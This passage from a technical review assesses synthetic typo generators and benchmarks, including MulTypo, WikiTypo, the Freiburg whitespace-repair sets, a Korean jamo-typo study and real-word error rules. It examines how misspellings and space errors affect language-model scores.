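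The typo rate counts typos rather than changed words, and a word can get a second typo even though its weight is halved after the first. In the example sentence, both typos land in the same word about 8% of the time. Repeats are more common at higher rates. In a long text with words of equal length, a nominal rate of 70% would change only about 57% of the words.

The public software package, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, also differs from the paper. It can use the keys above and below a letter as well as those beside it, and users can set the mix of errors. Its sample run sets a rate of 0.25 for a ten-word text, which should give two or three typos, but the printed output has four. Researchers who use the package should count the changed words themselves.

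### How closely the settings match real typing

Zhao and colleagues took the probabilities of the four operations from a 2012 study of keystroke logs. Such logs also record errors that typists correct immediately, so the mix of errors may differ from that in finished text. MulTypo makes transposition as likely as deletion or replacement, although transposition was the rarest operation in the scientific databases and in both of Peterson's texts.

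*Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (Kuznetsov and Urdiales, 2021) reports a similar pattern in 195,665 pairs of misspelt and corrected queries from the search function of HubSpot, a software company. Replacements accounted for 38.8% of the typos, insertions for 32.7%, deletions for 17.7% and transpositions for 10.8%. MulTypo transposes letters more than twice as often as HubSpot's users and inserts them less than half as often.

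The position weights have better support, since Kuznetsov and Urdiales also found more typos towards the end of a string. But MulTypo never selects the first letter and takes every replacement from a neighbouring key. Kukich's counts include many first-letter errors and many replacements from more distant keys.

MulTypo covers only physical keyboards. Touchscreen errors follow different patterns, and autocorrect changes many of them before the user sends the text. MulTypo also does not support Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and then choosing a character.

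### Do people find the typos natural?

Zhao and colleagues tested MulTypo against a naive generator that uses the same four operations but ignores the keyboard. For each language they took 30 sentences from Flores200, a collection for testing translation, and gave each generator 15 of them to misspell, five each at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At least 15 people per language then marked every sentence as natural or unnatural. The table gives the average number of sentences out of 15 that they called natural:

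| Language | MulTypo | Naive generator | Non-native judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 | 0 of 28 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 | 8 of 15 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 | 6 of 15 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 | 4 of 15 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 | 5 of 15 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 | 5 of 15 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 | 2 of 15 |
| Bengali | 8.87 | 6.20 | 8 of 15 |
| Georgian | 8.87 | 7.27 | 9 of 15 |
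| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 | 4 of 15 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 | 3 of 15 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 | 4 of 15 |

The test covered twelve languages, not seven as stated in the paper's text, and the paper lists the judges' fluency for all twelve. A preprint with the same title, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), has a table with only seven of the languages and the same scores for them, so the text was probably not updated when the other five were added. MulTypo's advantage is statistically significant in eleven of the twelve languages, not six of seven as the text states. In Arabic the naive generator scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

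The test shows that knowledge of the keyboard makes typos look more natural, but not that they look like real ones. The judges saw no real typos for comparison, so it's unclear how many of 15 sentences containing them they would have called natural. In every language, the judges found heavily misspelt sentences less natural, which lowered their scores, since few people misspell 70% of their words. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges were not native speakers, so those results are less reliable.

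Liu and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the sentences. Its judgements favoured MulTypo in all twelve languages, by 13.5 to 7.2 in English, though the difference was again not significant in Arabic. A language model can't replace human judges of what people type, but the result suggests that MulTypo's errors resemble text in the model's training data.

### Results for 18 models

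Zhao and colleagues tested three families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, at three sizes each. For each size, they tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. The largest has 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger proprietary models.

The five tasks were XNLI, the inference task from the WikiTypo experiments; Belebele, multiple-choice questions about a passage; MMMLU, exam questions; MGSM, school maths problems; and translation of Flores200 sentences to and from English. MulTypo changed the passages, questions and answer options but not the instructions. Each prompt also contained three solved examples, with typos in the questions but not in the correct answers.

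#### Tasks

Performance fell as the typo rate rose, but the size of the drop varied widely between benchmarks. At a 10% rate, the instruction-tuned Qwen models scored almost the same on XNLI as on clean text, but fell from over 50 to about 45 on Belebele. On MGSM, they fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at a 70% rate.

XNLI scores fell the least of the five tasks here, but the most of the three tasks tested by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The models' scores on clean text may explain part of the difference. The fine-tuned mT5 models in the earlier experiments all scored at least 69% on clean text. In a later comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma's 4-billion-parameter model scored 56% on XNLI with 10% typos. Random guessing gives 33%, so this model's score had less room to fall.

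Maths problems are vulnerable to typos because a solution has several steps, and a misread word in any of them can make the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues also limited each MGSM answer to 200 tokens. This may have added to the damage, because a model that needed extra steps to make sense of a misspelt problem could run out of tokens.

The researchers also gave the Qwen models 60 harder problems in each of five languages, taken from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy again generally fell as the typo rate rose, most in Bengali and Russian. With only 60 problems, however, one answer changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

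#### Model size

The next table gives each instruction-tuned model's average score with 10% typos and its loss relative to clean text. The last column converts the loss into percentage points:

| Model | Score with typos | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 21.46 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 48.50 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 59.11 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 16.30 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
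| OLMo 7B | 29.16 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 13B | 36.82 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 27.86 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 44.50 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 8B | 47.19 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, which is true of the relative losses in Gemma and OLMo. But measured in points, the mid-sized model lost the most in every family, and the smallest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as much as the largest.

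A newer French benchmark provides better evidence that size helps. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven tasks. Separate sets of questions had apostrophes removed, accents removed, or letters replaced with neighbouring ones on the French keyboard. Averaged over the three changes at the higher intensity, the loss fell from 1.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest, and from 1.3 to 0.6 in Gemma.

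The keyboard typos lowered scores the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points when they affected 10% of the words. Across the three kinds of change, correct answers turned wrong most often where the model had originally given its first and second choices similar probabilities. Yu and colleagues protected numbers, as MulTypo does, and checked more thoroughly that the labels still held. Two language models screened all 4,200 sets of questions, people reviewed 236 of them, and only four needed replacing.

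#### Instruction tuning and solved examples

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust. Gemma's tuned models fell from about 48 to 33 on MGSM at a typo rate of 40%, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models. The paper suggests that tuning may make models more brittle. But it bases this on losses in points, which tend to be larger for models that start higher, whereas it uses relative losses to compare model sizes. The data support the weaker conclusion that tuning doesn't protect against typos.

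Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help the models cope with typos either. The researchers tested prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. Gemma's and Qwen's scores rose with up to three examples, but the gap between scores on clean and misspelt text hardly changed.

#### Languages

With 10% typos, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali, OLMo 15.8% in Russian and Gemma 11.9% in Russian. The paper reports that English was consistently among the most robust languages. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Gemma's English score rose by 2%, from 56.4 to 57.5. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about a point between languages may well be noise.

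Typos also harmed translation from English less than translation into English. The typos are always in the source text, so this fits the finding that the models mostly handle misspelt English better than misspelt text in other languages.

### Three generators compared

To compare MulTypo with other generators, Zhao and colleagues ran Gemma's instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model on text from the naive generator, WikiTypo and MulTypo. The scores are averages for English, German, French and Hindi:

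| Rate | Generator | XNLI | Belebele | MMMLU | MGSM | Flores200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Naive | 56.25 | 74.83 | 35.73 | 46.90 | 35.47 |
| 10% | WikiTypo | 57.65 | 73.07 | 37.80 | 53.30 | 35.20 |
| 10% | MulTypo | 55.83 | 76.58 | 43.43 | 53.80 | 35.35 |
| 40% | Naive | 48.83 | 63.20 | 33.20 | 26.00 | 30.16 |
| 40% | WikiTypo | 50.20 | 63.62 | 33.90 | 36.20 | 28.12 |
| 40% | MulTypo | 49.30 | 64.90 | 37.52 | 42.70 | 31.39 |
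| 70% | Naive | 40.67 | 56.20 | 30.62 | 12.00 | 24.21 |
| 70% | WikiTypo | 38.80 | 52.65 | 30.45 | 16.40 | 22.47 |
| 70% | MulTypo | 43.20 | 61.85 | 31.27 | 38.80 | 29.68 |

In the table, MulTypo has the mildest effect of the three generators in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including all five at 70%. Its effect lies between those of the other two in only two comparisons, Flores200 at 10% and XNLI at 40%, and is the harshest in one, XNLI at 10%. This contradicts the paper's claim that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two.

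The gap between the generators is largest on MGSM. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, the score fell by 35 points with the naive generator and 37 with WikiTypo, but only 15 with MulTypo.

Liu and colleagues also compared MulTypo with the naive generator on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The naive typos lowered scores significantly more on Belebele and MGSM at every typo rate, and on Flores200 only at the 70% rate. On XNLI and MMMLU the differences were not significant at any rate.

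### Does realism make a test easier?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because similar ones occur in their training text. Earlier work on spelling correction gives this some indirect support, since training on realistic typos does seem to help a model correct real ones. Kuznetsov and Urdiales trained two identical correctors, one on typos that followed the patterns in HubSpot's queries and one on uniformly random typos. The first corrected 56.8% of the real search typos and the second 43.7%. Part of that gap arises because the researchers took the patterns from the same typos they tested on. On Wikipedia's list and two other collections of misspellings, the first corrector's advantage was between two and four points.

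WikiTypo's results are harder to reconcile with the idea. Its errors come from text that people wrote, yet at 70% it hurt performance more than random typing did on four of the five tasks. One likely reason, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, is that some of WikiTypo's edits changed a word's meaning, and a model has little chance of recovering the original word from those.

MulTypo imitates typing slips, but many real misspellings have other causes. In a sample of about 40 German errors from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation (2017)*, 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters. MulTypo can drop a letter, but it has no rule for spelling by sound. In the same study, no translation model trained only on synthetic errors did well on natural ones.

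Another weakness in the comparison of the three generators is that the same error rate setting may not change the same number of words, particularly when a generator draws its errors from a list. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation (2019)*, recorded errors for French, German and Czech changed only 20% to 50% of the tokens even at the maximum rate. If WikiTypo had similar limits, its errors did more damage than the naive typos while changing fewer words. Zhao and colleagues don't report the share of words each generator actually changed.

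The other weakness is the treatment of numbers. MulTypo protects them, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the naive generator does. If it doesn't, some of its MGSM problems no longer match the answer key. WikiTypo may have the same fault, because a corrected year such as 1992 for 1991 would pass its filters unless digits count as special characters.

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They tested LLaDA on GSM8K, the English collection behind MGSM. LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in an answer in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. When they swapped letters and digits at random, only 46% of the problems kept all their numbers, and the model solved 37%. With misspellings from Wikipedia's list, which left every number intact, it solved 76.5%.

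Altered numbers can spoil a maths test, but this experiment doesn't show that they explain the low scores. The model's reported score on clean problems is only 56%. Misspellings are unlikely to have raised its score by 20 points, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. Yadav and colleagues also had another model pick out the swapped problems whose numbers and question were still clear. LLaDA solved 33% of those, no more than it solved overall.

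A fairer comparison would give the naive generator MulTypo's protected words and its choice of words and positions, so that only the keyboard rules differed. Until someone runs that comparison, the size of the advantage from realistic typing remains uncertain. The risk of overstating a model's fragility is greatest at high typo rates. At 70%, Gemma scores 12.0 in maths with the naive generator's typos and 38.8 with MulTypo's. At 10%, which is still higher than the rate in the samples of natural text, the gap is about 7 points on MGSM and 8 on MMMLU, but less than 2 on the other three tasks.

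## Split words and missing spaces: the Freiburg benchmark and a Korean test

Split and segment errors need their own rules because the generators described so far mostly change letters inside a word. WikiTypo's single-word pairs can't move a space, and MulTypo moves one only when it swaps the space with the letter before it.

### What a changed space changes

The table shows the sentence "I had already filled in a lot of the form" without errors and then with one error at a time: letters in the wrong order, a split word and a missing space. The last column gives plausible subword tokens. These include spaces, shown as "␣", because many tokenisers store a space with the word that follows it.

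| Version | Number of words | Position of "form" | Tokens at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 10th | ␣already; ␣a, ␣lot |
| "alraedy" for "already" | 10 | 10th | ␣al, ra, edy |
| "al ready" for "already" | 11 | 11th | ␣al, ␣ready |
| "alot" for "a lot" | 9 | 9th | ␣al, ot |

The letter error damages one word and leaves the count alone. The split adds a word, and every later word moves one place to the right. The missing space removes a word, moves the later ones to the left, and replaces the tokens of both words it joins. (A letter error can also shift the later tokens, if the misspelt word needs more of them, but the words keep their places.)

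Word positions matter to any program that handles text word by word. If a task attaches a label to each word, for instance to mark names, splitting one word in two leaves the text with one more word than the answer key has labels. The system in *Cooperative Error Handling and Shallow Processing* (1995) could have handled a missing space with a simple addition, but an extra space was harder because the program looked at one word at a time. Given "the re", it could suggest "the red" but not "there". Hertel (2019), in *Neural Language Models for Spelling Correction*, a master's thesis at the University of Freiburg, found the same limit in most later correctors, which produce one output word for each input word.

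In another respect, a space error is mild, because it leaves every letter in the right order. To correct it, a reader only has to decide where the spaces belong.

### The Freiburg generators

Hertel built two test sets from the same 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. For the first, a program gives each word, except numbers and symbols, a 20% chance of being selected. A selected word usually gets one error, but a fifth of selected words get two. Each error has an 80% chance of being a letter edit, a 10% chance of being a split at a random position, and a 10% chance of being a merger with the next word. A split can turn "algorithm" into "algo rithm", a merger can turn "algorithm runs" into "algorithmruns", and a letter edit and a split together can produce "amlgori thm".

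The second test set uses recorded misspellings and contains almost no space errors. Of 4,102 affected words, seven were split and four were missing a space. Collections of typos consist mainly of single words, so anyone who wants space errors at a useful rate has to add them with a separate rule.

Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, did that in a larger benchmark. By "tokenization" they mean dividing a text into words, not into subword tokens. Their generator for typed text has a 10% chance of replacing each word with a recorded misspelling. It draws on 228,414 misspellings from a list by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, from Twitter and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Half are used for training and development and the other half for testing, so a program can't score well by memorising the misspellings. Independently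 of the misspellings, the generator inserts and deletes spaces at a fixed average rate per word.

Scanned text needed a different model, since a scanner's errors come in clusters where the print is bad. Bast and colleagues estimated its settings from 500 passages of old scientific articles that they had corrected by hand:

1. Insert a hyphen into 3.5% of the words that could be divided at the end of a line.
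2. Start a damaged stretch at 5.8% of words.
3. Draw the length of the stretch, and its rates of added spaces, missing spaces and wrong characters, from the stretches in the corrected articles.
4. Choose the wrong characters according to how often real scanning software confuses them.

The benchmark has six parts. Two contain naturally occurring errors, from the scanned articles (ACL) and from text that a program extracted from PDF files. The other four contain errors produced by the generators.

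| Test set | Passages | With a space error | Added spaces | Missing spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, scanned articles | 500 | 190 | 1,160 | 297 |
| arXiv, simulated scanning | 10,000 | 3,570 | 14,242 | 3,798 |
| arXiv, PDF extraction | 10,000 | 1,274 | 2,355 | 594 |
| Wiki, space errors only | 10,000 | 6,502 | 7,681 | 7,261 |
| Wiki+, misspellings and space errors | 10,000 | 1,310 | 726 | 727 |
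| Wiki+ without any spaces | 10,000 | 9,590 | 0 | 141,750 |

The scanning model reproduces the errors in real scans well. Added spaces outnumber missing ones by nearly four to one in both the real and the simulated scans. The errors also cluster, with about five in each affected arXiv passage, whereas an affected Wiki+ sentence usually has just one.

Wiki+ is the closest of the six to what people type. It is meant to have one space error per 100 words, and the counts match that almost exactly. It is also meant to misspell 10% of words, but in a sample of 1,000 sentences only 920 of 15,369 words (6%) were misspelt, probably because many words have no entry in the test half of the collection. This shortfall happens to make the mix of errors more realistic. Space errors make up about 14% of all errors, where they would have made up about 9% if the full 10% of words had been misspelt. Kukich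 found a share of 15% in telephone conversations, which Bast and colleagues took as their guide.

The balance between the two kinds of space error is less realistic. Wiki+ has as many added spaces as missing ones, whereas Kukich's hurried typists left out far more spaces than they added, and Mitton's pupils, writing by hand, added far more than they left out. The errors are also placed too randomly. *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (2025) describes a generator that is 50% more likely to pick a word with punctuation when it deletes a space, because real data showed that pattern. A similar rule for splits would favour the points where the parts of a compound word meet, because people split words there.

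### Repairing the spaces

The Freiburg group built the benchmark to test programs that put spaces back. Their best design combined two neural networks that work on single characters. One reads from left to right and predicts the next character. The other takes the whole passage with its spaces removed and estimates where the spaces belong. A penalty for each change stops the program from altering spaces that were already right.

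The table compares this program with the corrections that Google Docs suggested in 2021. The F-score combines the share of space errors that a program fixes with the share of its changes that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Google's scores come from smaller samples for every set except ACL.

| Test set | Google Docs | Freiburg program |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, scanned articles | 54.7 | 89.6 |
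| arXiv, simulated scanning | 60.8 | 97.5 |
| arXiv, PDF extraction | 2.5 | 84.6 |
| Wiki, space errors only | 74.0 | 98.7 |
| Wiki+, misspellings and space errors | 66.3 | 93.7 |
| Wiki+ without any spaces | 12.4 | 99.4 |

Misspellings make the spaces harder to restore. When the researchers trained the same program on clean text only, its score on Wiki+ fell from 93.7 to 86.5. That version tended to split misspelt words, turning "unwnted" into "unw nted", and to join fragments that happened to form a word, turning "s well" (a typo for "as well") into "swell".

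Wrong spaces also make misspellings harder to correct, at least when space errors are frequent. In the text without spaces, Google Docs corrected 4% of the misspelt words, but 81% after the Freiburg program had restored the spaces. On Wiki+, which has one space error per 100 words, correcting the spaces first raised the figure only from 75.0% to 75.2%. When space errors occur at a natural rate, then, they rarely fall on misspelt words, so a test builder can measure the two kinds of error separately without losing much.

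These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2020 program took 2.6 seconds to process a kilobyte of text, roughly a long paragraph. *Fast Whitespace Correction with Encoder-Only Transformers* (Bast, Hertel and Walter, 2023) replaced it with a tool that repairs over 200 kilobytes a second, around 500 times as fast. The new tool's F-scores range from 87.5% on difficult text to 99% on text without spaces, but they are averaged over passages, so they aren't directly comparable with the older scores.

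The best corrector in Hertel's thesis reached F-scores of about 95% on random splits and 96% on missing spaces, compared with 92% on single-letter edits and 81% on words with several edits. It chose its corrections using a small language model, so even in 2019 such a model could recover from most random space errors.

### Four kinds of split

Random splits are easy partly because most of them leave obvious debris. Bijoy, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *A transformer-based spelling error correction framework for Bangla*, the paper that introduced DPCSpell, divide splits into four subtypes. English has all four:

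| Subtype | Example | What a dictionary look-up catches |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts valid | "now here" for "nowhere" | nothing |
| Neither part valid | "thi nk" for "think" | "thi" and "nk" |
| Only the left part valid | "govern ment" for "government" | "ment" |
| Only the right part valid | "al ready" for "already" | "al" |

The first subtype is the hardest to notice because only the rest of the sentence can reveal the error, and sometimes even that doesn't. Splitting "nowhere" turns "The keys were nowhere" into "The keys were now here", which is also grammatical but means the opposite. If a test question depends on where the keys were, the split breaks label preservation.

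DPCSpell's own scores do not contradict this, although it restored 96.4% of the splits with two valid parts and 94.0% of those with none. It received each word on its own, and every item in the test contained an error, so it had to correct errors but not detect whether a phrase like "now here" was one. Two whole words give a better clue to the original word than two fragments do.

Only 7% of the splits in DPCSpell's collection produce two valid words, a far smaller share than in Mitton's school essays. To imitate the pupils' errors, a generator would have to look up both halves of each possible split and keep only the splits where both are words.

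### Deleted spaces in Korean exam questions

The clearest comparison of how recent language models handle space errors and letter errors comes from Korean. Korean writers combine letters, called jamo, into square blocks that each stand for a syllable. The block 감 (*gam*) contains ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. Each jamo has its own key, so a typing slip can change part of a block. Dropping the last letter of 감 leaves 가, another valid syllable, while other slips leave loose jamo in the text. Spaces separate units that are roughly words, often a noun with its particles attached.

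*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared deleted spaces with four types of error inside syllables. It used KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean examinations in 45 subjects. A generator changed the questions but not the answer options. It applied one type of error at a time, at five rates from 5% to 25%, which gave 875,750 misspelt questions. The models were two sizes of LG's Korean and English model EXAONE, SK Telecom's Korean model A.X-3.1-Light, and Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3-4B. Each had to give the letter of its answer without working through the problem first.

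The table gives the robustness drop in percentage points, averaged over the five rates:

| Model | Score on clean text | Deleted space | Repeated jamo | Neighbouring key | Missing final jamo | Swapped jamo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

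Deleting spaces lowered scores by at most 0.3 points, while the most harmful type of error inside syllables lowered them by 3.5 to 5.8 points. At the highest error rate, errors inside syllables lowered the larger EXAONE model's score by up to 10 points, but every model still scored close to its clean-text result when spaces were deleted.

Errors inside syllables also did more harm than deleted spaces on HRM8K, a set of 8,011 maths problems that require a written solution. The worst error inside syllables lowered scores by 4.7 to 7.5 points. Deleting spaces lowered the two EXAONE models' scores by 0.8 and 0.5 points and made no difference to Qwen's, while A.X scored 0.3 points higher without the spaces. On KMMLU, two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, also lost more points from errors inside syllables than from deleted spaces. The random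 choice of syllables doesn't explain the results. When the researchers regenerated the whole test twice with new random seeds, no model's average moved by more than 0.07 points.

#### Unequal doses

The comparison has one flaw, which the paper mentions in a footnote. The error rate is a share of the spaces for deleted spaces, but a share of the syllables for the other errors, and Korean text has several syllables for each space. The paper's sample sentence has 11 syllables and three spaces, so at the 25% rate the generator would alter two syllables but delete only one space.

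As a rough correction, the drops for deleted spaces can be multiplied by four, because there are about four syllables to a space. This assumes that the damage grows in proportion to the number of errors, and it gives drops of 0.4 to 1.2 points. In each model this is still less than the drop for repeated jamo, the mildest of the other errors, but the gap is much smaller than in the table. The ranking probably still holds, but the claim that deleted spaces do almost no harm is less certain.

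#### Why the models coped

Lee and Lee suggest that the tokeniser recovers many of the lost word boundaries. It may split two Korean words written together into much the same pieces as when there is a space between them. They infer this from the scores and did not compare the tokens directly.

They did measure the differences inside the models. For each model, they took the layer in which clean and misspelt questions differed most and calculated the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. Averaged over the four models, this relative distance was 0.009 for deleted spaces and between 0.052 and 0.164 for the other errors. The models thus represented questions with missing spaces almost the same way as clean ones. This fits the explanation about tokens, but it would also fit models that had seen many missing spaces in training and had learned to ignore them.

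Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores on both clean and misspelt questions. On KMMLU, it made only the larger EXAONE model more robust, reducing its drop for swapped jamo from 5.8 to 4.9 points. In the other three models, errors inside syllables lowered scores by as much as before, or more. Qwen's largest drop grew from 4.2 to 6.2 points because reasoning helped more with clean questions than with misspelt ones. Correcting the Korean with a program before the model read it also helped little and often lowered the score.

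#### The check against recorded errors

To find out whether people make these errors, Lee and Lee sorted 729,755 errors from AI-Hub, a Korean public data collection, into their five types. The collection covers text entered by keyboard and by voice. An error can belong to more than one type, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Errors | Spaces | Wrong jamo | Missing final jamo | Repeated jamo | Swapped jamo | None of these |
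|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.1% | 34.4% | 18.9% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Keyboard only | 43.5% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The five types cover 96.2% of the recorded errors, which is good evidence that the researchers chose the right ones. But the test weights all five equally, so this coverage doesn't show that the test as a whole is realistic. Swapped jamo caused the largest drop in both EXAONE models but make up less than 2% of recorded errors, while space errors are the most common type and caused the smallest drop. A test that followed the recorded shares would therefore produce a smaller drop than the average of the five columns above.

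### Does the finding carry over to English?

There is reason to expect the Korean result to hold in English. A missing space leaves the letters intact in any language, and an English tokeniser can often recover the words too. "Filledin" may well be split into "filled" and "in", although the second token would lack its usual leading space. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) adds evidence that unfamiliar tokens needn't do much harm. It reports that instruction-tuned models coped with ordinary text split in unusual ways, down to single characters, while base models could not produce coherent output. The tolerance appeared in the first stage of instruction training. If the same holds for missing spaces, the Korean result may not extend to base models.

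Missing spaces are also riskier in English. A tokeniser might cut "thenext" into "then" and "ext", whereas Korean has fewer wrong places to cut because each syllable is a single character. Some English pairs also merge into a different word, as when "a part" becomes "apart". The result is a common token with nearly the opposite meaning, so a tokeniser won't split it. And if Korean models tolerate missing spaces because Korean writers leave out so many, English models have been trained on fewer examples.

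There is little direct evidence from English. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, splits, mergers and several other changes to well-known English test sets. On six multiple-choice sets, the most harmful change to words lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for six open models. These figures cover only the worst change on each test set, so they don't show how much splits or mergers lowered scores. But for a further experiment on the most harmful changes to words, *Brittlebench* used typos, the deletion of short function words, and extra spaces between words. It left out splits and mergers, which agrees with the Korean ranking. Splitting words also hardly altered the order in which the open models ranked, though they could all have lost points.

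The Korean test never added spaces, so it didn't test split words. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied those in English in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. Their program puts a space in a set share of the gaps between letters within words, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The models saw two versions of a long document and had to list the lines missing from one of them. In a second task, they had to list added lines.

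Tong and colleagues tested eight model variants. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, accuracy fell as spaces were added, was lowest at a moderate rate, and partly recovered as the text approached single letters. Tong and colleagues think that models read normal text as words and fully separated text as letters, and that neither method works well on a mixture. In support, they found that the effect shrank when the splits were regular, each coming after a word's first letter. Doubling the spaces between words had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Romanou and colleagues' finding that extra spaces did harm, though the tasks and models differed.

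The recovery has little bearing on ordinary typing. A six-letter word has five gaps, so at the lowest rate of 10% the program splits 41% of such words, whereas Wiki+ has about one split per 200 words. The task is also unusually demanding because the model must match lines exactly. When the researchers gave the models 500 maths problems from GSM8K, one at a time, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their maximum scores at every rate, even with a space after every letter, and only Gemini showed the dip.

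Random splits and missing spaces at natural rates therefore probably do little damage when strong models answer short English questions, and less than the same number of letter errors. An experiment could settle this fairly easily by testing the same English questions with an equal number of deleted spaces, added spaces or changed letters. It should measure the effect of splits such as "now here" separately, because the Korean test and the random splits in English provide little evidence about errors that leave two valid words.

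## Making real-word errors: "Correcting the Autocorrect"

Splitting "nowhere" into "now here" leaves two valid words, but most generators produce real-word errors only by accident. To produce them on purpose, a generator needs a rule that always ends in a valid word. Three such rules are common:

- **Random edit with a dictionary check.** The program changes a letter at random, looks up the result, and keeps the change only if the result is a word.
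- **Confusion set.** The program holds lists of words that people mix up, such as "their", "there" and "they're", and replaces one member of a list with another.
- **Homophone swap.** The program uses a pronunciation dictionary to find a different word that sounds the same.

### Three rules, one sentence

The table shows the rules applied to "We were quite sure that their plan was better than ours". The example assumes three confusion sets: their/there/they're, than/then and quite/quiet.

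| Result | Random edit | Confusion set | Homophone | Would a reader take it for a human error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "then" for "than" | yes | yes | no | Yes, it is a common mistake |
| "quiet" for "quite" | yes | yes | no | Yes, it is a common mistake |
| "there" for "their" | no | yes | yes | Yes, it is a common mistake |
| "hours" for "ours" | yes | no | yes | Yes, from someone spelling by sound |
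| "sire" for "sure" | yes | no | no | Yes, because *i* is next to *u* |
| "wee" for "we" | yes | no | yes | Only as a key pressed twice |
| "butter" for "better" | yes | no | no | Probably not, because *u* is far from *e* |
| "clan" for "plan" | yes | no | no | No, because the sentence still makes sense |

The confusion sets give the most natural errors, but they leave most of the sentence unchanged. Random edits apply to many more words but produce most of the odd results. They also miss "there" for "their", one of the best-known real-word errors in English, because it takes two edits.

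"Clan" is the worst result for a test. Nobody reading "their clan was better than ours" would suspect an error, so a model that takes the sentence literally is reading it correctly.

Random edits imitate typing slips, and homophone swaps imitate the errors of writers who don't know which spelling is right. The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* gives "there" for "three" as an example of a slip and "piece" for "peace" as an example of a homophone error. A generator with only one of these rules misses the other kind of error. Which words are homophones also depends on accent. For example, "pour" and "poor" sound alike to only some English speakers.

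People can compile confusion sets by hand, from expertise or recorded errors, but they have to do this again for each language. A program can instead build a set for each word from all the dictionary words one edit away. In a list like their/there/they're, any member can replace any other, but this isn't always true of the automatic sets. For example, the set for "as" contains both "a" and "ask", but those two words are two edits apart, so neither is in the other's set.

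### How often a slip forms a word by accident

Most random edits fail the dictionary check because English uses only some combinations of letters. Kukich cites a 1972 study by Harmon, who found that 42% of possible letter pairs never occur in a large sample of published English. Replacing one letter of a word at random creates at least one of these pairs 70% of the time.

Using a list of about 350,000 words, Peterson estimated that 16% of errors, weighted by word frequency, accidentally produce a real word. The figure is 10% with a 50,000-word dictionary and 2% with a small one, because fewer of the results count as words.

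The rate also depends on the length of the word, as "form" and "government" show:

| Word | Possible single edits | Results that are common words |
|---|---|---|
| form | 255 | for, forms, forum, from, dorm, norm, worm, firm, farm, foam, ford, fore, fork, fort |
| government | 597 | governments |

About 5.5% of the edits to "form" give a common word, compared with less than 0.2% of the edits to "government", because words make up a much smaller share of possible ten-letter strings than of four-letter ones. A larger dictionary would add rarer neighbours of "form", such as "corm".

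If a generator applies the random-edit rule by picking a word and an edit together, and starts again whenever the result is not a word, it will change "form" about 33 times as often as "government", concentrating the errors in short words. Picking the word first and then choosing from a list of its valid neighbours gives both words the same chance of being changed, although words without any neighbours are still never changed.

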